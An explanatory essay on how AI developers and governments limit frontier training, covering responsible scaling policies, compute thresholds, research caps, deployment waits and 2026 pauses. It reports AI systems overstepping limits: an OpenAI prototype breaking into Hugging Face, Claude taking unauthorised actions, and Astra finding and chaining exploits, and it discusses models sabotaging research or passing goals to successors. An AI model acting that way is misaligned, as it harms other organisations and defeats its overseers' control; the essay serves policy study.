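Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. The main reason the policy gives is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others train without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

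Anthropic added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this capability out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

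Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. A company that is unsure whether its model has reached the threshold will struggle to persuade them, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

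Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that the change was further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Painter also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

The competition argument is weaker than it looks. In the previous section's worked example, a rival's plans changed the decision a lot only if the rival was reckless, and Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the promise and relied on the old footnote if a reckless rival appeared. The argument from ambiguity is stronger. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached the third level, it applied that level's safeguards, and the burden was reasonable. If it did the same at a level whose safeguards nobody can build, it would have to stop indefinitely because of a test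 result it could not interpret. Some people would think that was right, but it is a much bigger promise than the one Anthropic thought it was making in 2023.

### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. It mainly requires the company to publish regular risk reports, each explaining why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer approve every report and decide what to do about development and release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

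None of these duties begins when a training run begins. The earliest formal review that Anthropic describes in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes place before a model is deployed internally. Anthropic writes in its policy that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The company still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

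- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

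The most likely situation is probably that a few rivals are close behind and nobody outside knows how good their precautions are. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It does say it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and since version 3.1 of its policy in April it has stated plainly that it remains free to do so. It could therefore put off pretraining in November 2026 without first finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

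### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecasting

The threshold for automated AI research is the part of the policy that depends most on forecasts. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling of the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

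Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since February. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors, such as a shortage of compute, slow it by as much. Progress would then be steady, and Anthropic sees no strong reason to expect it to accelerate out of control. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

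On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a system card judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

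It makes sense to count expectations of faster progress, because the research behind it is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test scores. A company that waits for the scores will always act late. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously not noticed a significant acceleration until after it happened.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it kept METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts for future models. The measured rate was also hard to agree on. Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted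 that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to doing more security research, recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for problems, and getting an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and has important redactions. It does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only if a model is "highly capable", and it is unclear whether meeting the threshold based on expectations makes any particular model qualify.

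### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a rule much like Anthropic's old one. A model at the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be enough at the "Critical" level, it is supposed to halt further development of a model that reaches it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it has promised to say so publicly.

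The "Critical" rule first applied in 2026. After the early tests could not rule out this level for hacking, OpenAI ran more tests. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. All of this evidence came from a model that already existed, so the rule could limit its further development but not prevent its creation.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes what the company wanted to add. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI aspires to make them a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, and said it was still working on a framework to codify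 the practices. The requirement would apply earlier than a pre-release test but still after pretraining, when the developer has a model to examine.

A later proposal would apply to other companies too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify the first limit or what would count as passing the check, and whether it would ever stop a developer depends on both.

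Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The third version, from September 2025, requires a safety case before the release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. For some abilities related to AI research, it also requires one before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind presents many of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because it thinks they will work only if other developers adopt them too. It took this position a year before Anthropic did.

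Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model and restrict access to a few experts if it judged that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and that the company could not reduce the risk enough. "Uniquely" meant that the model had to provide something existing tools did not, so one that merely matched a competitor's would not meet the test. Meta, too, decided for itself whether the condition applied.

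### The Seoul commitments

These policies partly carry out the promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, if they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

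As written, this last promise applies earlier than any of the company policies described above, because a company can decide before a model exists not to develop it. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, what evidence to use, and when it is appropriate to assess a model before training. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces only embarrassment.

The companies also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the details that they could not publish. Belfield's list of what to have on file before a run would make this promise more specific. A government that received such a list would still have no power to stop the run, but it could prepare for a large jump in capability. It could also compare the forecast with the test results afterwards and learn which developers forecast well, which nobody outside the companies can judge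 today.

### Compute as a legal trigger

Legislators who want to regulate a model before it exists need something they can measure in advance, and most have chosen training compute. The table lists the main rules that use it, including two that are not in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Duty before or at the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission |
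| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | None specific to a run |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None specific to a run |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Report planned training and security measures to the federal government |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Have security, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol |

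Training compute in FLOP is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 56 trillion. A developer knows its parameter and token counts when it plans the run, so it can tell before training starts whether a rule based on compute will apply, while no test of dangerous abilities can give an answer that early.

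But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute each year. California's law at least counts later fine-tuning and RL along with pretraining. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on RL, its model crosses the threshold late in RL, possibly months after training began. A compute threshold works best for deciding which companies should answer further questions, not as the only test.

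SB 1047 came closest to regulating the decision to train. Its first draft required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and imposed heavier duties if it could not. The legislature later dropped this requirement and passed a bill that instead required precautions a developer could take without knowing what the model would be able to do. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

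### The European Union

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. In its guidelines, the Commission tells companies to estimate the total compute before a large pretraining run begins, since they allocate it in advance. The notice should therefore usually arrive before the run is far along.

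In the notice, the developer has to show only that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities. Once the Act covers a model, the developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market.

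The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It is therefore unclear how far officials could act on a model that its developer never meant to sell, such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details what developers should do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code.

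The code requires forecasting more explicitly than any other policy or law discussed here. Each company defines tiers of risk and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But the forecast covers the company's models in general, and the company need not predict what a particular planned training run will produce.

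During development, the companies must run light, mostly automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute, and they must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This seems similar to the promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them. The EU's AI Office can question that reasoning, so a company that signed the code has less freedom than one following only its own policy.

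### California and New York

SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Stricter requirements apply to companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover how the company reviews those risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but the law does not mention the decision to train one.

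A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use. If it breaks the law, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law also requires a company to follow its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, California could penalise it for skipping a forecast. This gives careful companies a reason to promise less. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it noted that it keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the better-known policy.

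New York's original RAISE bill would have required a company to write and publish a safety protocol before training a model large enough to bring it under the law for the first time. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with wording based on California's SB 53, which has no such rule. New York does give companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and is creating an office to oversee developers.

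### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal rules that would cover the start of training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers now need to slow down enough to make the transition to powerful AI safely. He wants legislation because a company that acts alone cannot hold back its rivals. Anthropic gave the same reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

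Under Amodei's proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its precautions work as it describes. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.

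The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and a developer could do some of this work well before training. An inspector can check whether the weights will be secure against theft and whether the company will monitor reinforcement learning from the first day, because both depend on what the company has already built. Evidence about the planned model's alignment can come only from its predecessors, because the model does not exist yet. The hardest case would be a company with good security and monitoring whose planned model might be extremely capable. Officials would have to rely on a forecast to block that training run, and the company could reasonably object that no one can forecast dangerous abilities reliably.

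Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects such disputes to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He supports the power to block training despite "many huge problems with this", because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His main objection is that the plan does not go far enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have nearly that long a lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

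*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company had begun to follow the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, and that version does not require a risk assessment when training begins.

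## Limits on training that need no capability forecast

Under Amodei's plan, officials would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before it is trained, which nobody can yet do reliably. A government or company could avoid this problem by limiting something it can count in advance. It could cap the compute of a single training run, cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, or set the number of days before a new model may help build the next one. These are called input limits because they restrict the resources that go into AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes them as easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game.

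### A cap on the compute of one run

The simplest rule sets a maximum number of floating-point operations for any training run. The developer calculates the planned total from the number of parameters and training tokens, then adds what it expects to use on reinforcement learning. An auditor can check the figure against the hardware. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the developer had the chips for that long but reports a much smaller run, it has to account for the remaining chip time.

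A company could evade the cap by using a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. It could also train a model up to the cap, declare it finished, and start a "new" run from the same weights, unless the regulator counts all the compute that ever went into a set of weights. The count is harder for a small model that learned from a large model's answers, because somebody has to decide how much of the large model's compute to include.

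A developer can also make a lot of progress without exceeding a cap on the size of training runs. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a cap would have left most of its research unrestricted. If that research makes algorithms three times as efficient every year, the largest permitted run will have nine times as much effective compute after two years. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the cap to a ninth its original size over the same period.

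If a rule delays training but not research, better methods pile up, and the next permitted run may bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Someone could also steal the methods before that run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the unused progress a "software overhang". According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if companies can then largely catch up with where they would have been. Raising a cap slowly should therefore be safer than lifting it all at once.

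Because of these gaps, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a cap on training runs only as a backup. Its main proposal is a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development. Below that cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with its use.

### What compute shows about ability

A cap on training compute reduces danger only if compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, note that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous abilities that no existing model has shown. That is a reason to use a measure, such as compute, that doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right test.

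Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is the best first filter regulators have, since it tends to rise with ability and developers know it before a training run. They considered it too crude to determine alone which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, who was much more critical that year, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Because small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before, she argued, a fixed threshold would probably miss many dangerous models.

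Developments since then mostly support Hooker. Zhang and colleagues found that the maths scores small models can reach have risen greatly since 2022, but their scores on a broad knowledge test have risen much less. A cap on compute would therefore probably limit a model's knowledge more than its skill at maths or programming.

RL also makes compute harder to count. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. If a model with 300 billion parameters writes 50 trillion tokens of attempts, the writing alone takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of a 10^26 cap. A rule that counted only the training steps would leave out this compute.

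The training total doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer. If a user lets a model try a task twenty times, that compute grows twentyfold. A regulator could limit how much compute a company uses to run its models, but that would also restrict ordinary customers.

### A cap on the share spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a four-step cap that covers experiments as well as final training runs.

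1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, then sorts the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work.
3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks.
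4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

In one example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, with the rest idle or screening for misuse. Under a cap on research, it would move most of the research compute to serving customers, which brings in money. The cap therefore costs the company less than switching the chips off would.

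The scheme also covers much of what a cap on single runs misses, including the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning and the AI agents that work for the company's own researchers. It covers customers' use only if the company trains on the results.

A company could cheat by using someone else's chips or by calling capability work safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026) published a longer version under the same title, in which they admit that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They also warn that people may misreport without deliberately lying, because many cases are borderline. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

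*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier paper from the AI Futures Project, which is also behind this proposal, suggests another way to handle the borderline cases. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could then use. But companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real models.

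### How much time a research cap might gain

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra time to agree on something more durable.

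Simple arithmetic suggests that a year is roughly the right size. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute will return to the old level after about 16 months. The cap leaves research compute about 16 months behind where it would have been, but doesn't stop it from growing. Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, suggests a stricter version that limits research to 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, an amount that would stay fixed as they built more data centres.

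The effect also depends on how much research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, which runs on the same chips as the experiments. If the cap reduced only the compute for experiments, by a factor of 4.3, progress would fall to about 52% of its former speed. If it also reduced AI labour by that factor, progress would fall to 23%. The real figure would probably lie between these, since human researchers would still contribute.

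Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent speedup, rather than the 80% METR estimated, because the company would have had good reason to increase its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If so, caps on that compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a deeper cut, to a tenth of a company's research compute. Its median estimate is that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8 times. The estimate assumes the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in equal proportion. A company free to choose would cut the least useful work first and lose less speed.

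### A waiting period before the next model

Under the third kind of limit, a company may train and test a new model, but for a fixed time it may not use the model to improve later ones.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together, take longer to find. The auditor could allow early use of one named model in an emergency.

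Under this proposal, the developer may keep training the model during the wait. If the rule blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate while training was paused.

An auditor has to check that none of the company's computers are running the new model for research. Lifland points out that this means accounting for all of the company's chips, much as under a research cap. The company could also release the model to customers and have an outside firm do the research, or it could use a competitor's newer model, so the auditor would need to look for both.

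Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after finishing any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research on making later models more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said this period could grow over time. As worded, the promise lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier.

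In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If companies had to wait only after major new models, they could keep using a series of slightly better ones, and the delay would be shorter. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

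Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, estimates a larger total delay from the 14-day waits but still finds it hopelessly small. If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its AI, the waits add up to 84 days. This assumes that no progress happens during the waits, although the rule lets staff continue working with the previous model.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessment. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to favor a long wait, such as nine months, before a company uses a new model for research. The wait delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public might also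 get each model before the company could use it for research, so outsiders would know more about what AI can do. And if AI turns out not to speed up research much, the wait would slow research only slightly, so people who doubt that AI will speed it up much have less reason to object.

A research cap also slows the company down immediately, whereas a wait matters most later, when each new model would have greatly sped up research. In their comparison, elifland and romeo find caps about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine them.

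### Input limits or risk assessment

The main alternative is to let development continue until someone judges a model too dangerous. Amodei wants such a rule alongside the waiting period. The proposal would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

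*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a rule under which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even with a perfect test for dangerous models, the company's methods would keep improving until a model failed the test, and by then a thief could steal the methods needed to build a dangerous model. Other countries would also find it hard to trust a promise to stop later, but could see a company slowing down now. The rule might also discourage companies from giving models difficult tests, since bad behaviour could halt their work.

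Westover also argues that no such test exists. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its own biology tests supports this.

However, input limits treat careful and careless companies alike. Under a 15% cap, a company with excellent monitoring gets no more research compute than one with no monitoring, and the cap may delay a model that would have been harmless. The AI Futures Project made this objection itself in *How to pace the US frontier*. A company that catches its model trying to make the next one share its goals should withdraw that model and fix the problem, and slowing down is a poor substitute. A good system of risk assessment would also reward companies for choosing safer designs that need more compute.

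The group said then that a well-run system of this kind would be the best option, though a badly run one could displace rules that are harder to game. Westover's later argument is compatible with that view because it concerns what regulators could do well today. A uniform cap also gives a government less room to punish a company it dislikes than a disputed safety judgement would.

Westover's argument is stronger for training than for release, because a safety judgement made before training has to rest on a forecast. Once the model exists, it can be tested, and a release rule that ignored the results would discard good evidence. Leicht suggests combining input limits and safety standards with direct limits on how fast capabilities may advance.

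### Whether limits help rivals

A country that limits its own companies may lose ground to one that doesn't. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could limit its companies and still stay ahead of China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies cut capability research to 15% of their compute while Chinese companies devoted 64% of theirs to it, the American companies would still be using about twice as much compute for that research.

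But Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while American companies competed with one another. If three American companies each had a third of the country's compute, each would have about 30% less for research than a single Chinese project using all of China's available compute. The American advantage in compute would also shrink if export controls on chips failed. The case for a strict cap on American companies is therefore much weaker if China can pool its compute.

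On the other hand, slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they train partly on the outputs of American models and may copy or steal American methods. Parrack thinks limits may slow the United States little or not at all relative to China. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but they would no longer need to copy American companies once they caught up.

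### Who chooses the number

Regulators can apply a 15% cap or a 60-day wait without predicting what a particular model will be able to do. But someone has to choose those numbers, and they usually justify the choice with an estimate of how long the limit would delay dangerous AI. That estimate is also a forecast, and it depends on disputed assumptions about how AI progress works.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models time horizons as growing in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, going from a 27-hour horizon to 160 hours, about a month of work, would take around 9 months. At half the rate, it would take around 18. This delay depends on the assumption that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms rapidly without more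 hardware. Somebody who expects one would need a much lower cap to get the same 9-month delay.

Most proposals also need some measure of ability to decide which models they cover. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and annawang's applies to any model substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton suggests allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This rule avoids choosing a length of time, but the company still has to judge when a model is safe to release, and Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself.

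Even so, a regulator needs a less precise forecast to choose a cap than to block a particular run. It has to estimate how fast the whole field is moving, which has been easier than predicting a specific dangerous skill, and it can correct mistakes as it goes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely and that caps rising at an adjustable rate would be better. The AI Futures Project would have auditors regularly measure the companies' newest internal models and change the required shares if capabilities advanced too fast. The regulator would then rely on tests of existing models, but it would learn of a sudden jump only after someone had trained the model.

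## How OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed reinforcement learning (RL) after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's delay also followed hacking tests in which a new model had done alarmingly well. Anthropic delayed training again in November. This was the only delay that came before pretraining, and the company announced it without forecasting what the new model would be able to do.

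| Delay | Training held back | Reason the company gave | Work done in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks | RL on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | Isolating research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | The incident and early tests of Astra | Smaller training runs, tests and stricter security |
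| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | High-risk RL | Unauthorised actions by Claude | A system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, but the pause had probably begun in July. By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

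Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored code execution in a safer form fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During that time, it isolated its research systems more strictly, attacked them to find weak points, and extended its monitoring.

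OpenAI could decide to pause without a capability forecast because its models had just broken into another company. The pause included models intended for release, even though the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant to be released. OpenAI therefore seems to have concluded that the problem was how it trained and tested models in general. That conclusion is reasonable, since the first warning signs had appeared during training.

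OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, so a company that monitors all its RL this way needs the extra compute in every later run.

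### The early evidence about Astra

OpenAI's concern about Astra came from tests, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. By 7 August, the company thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can plan new attacks from a high-level goal, or if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), early results suggested that Astra might be able to do the second.

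OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work with Astra before it was sure what the model could do. It monitored the model whenever it used tools, not only in training and tests. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on a model because of the model's hacking ability.

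The next round of tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. Its researchers built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. In one attack, it also used two flaws that nobody had known about.

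Security experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra produced a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

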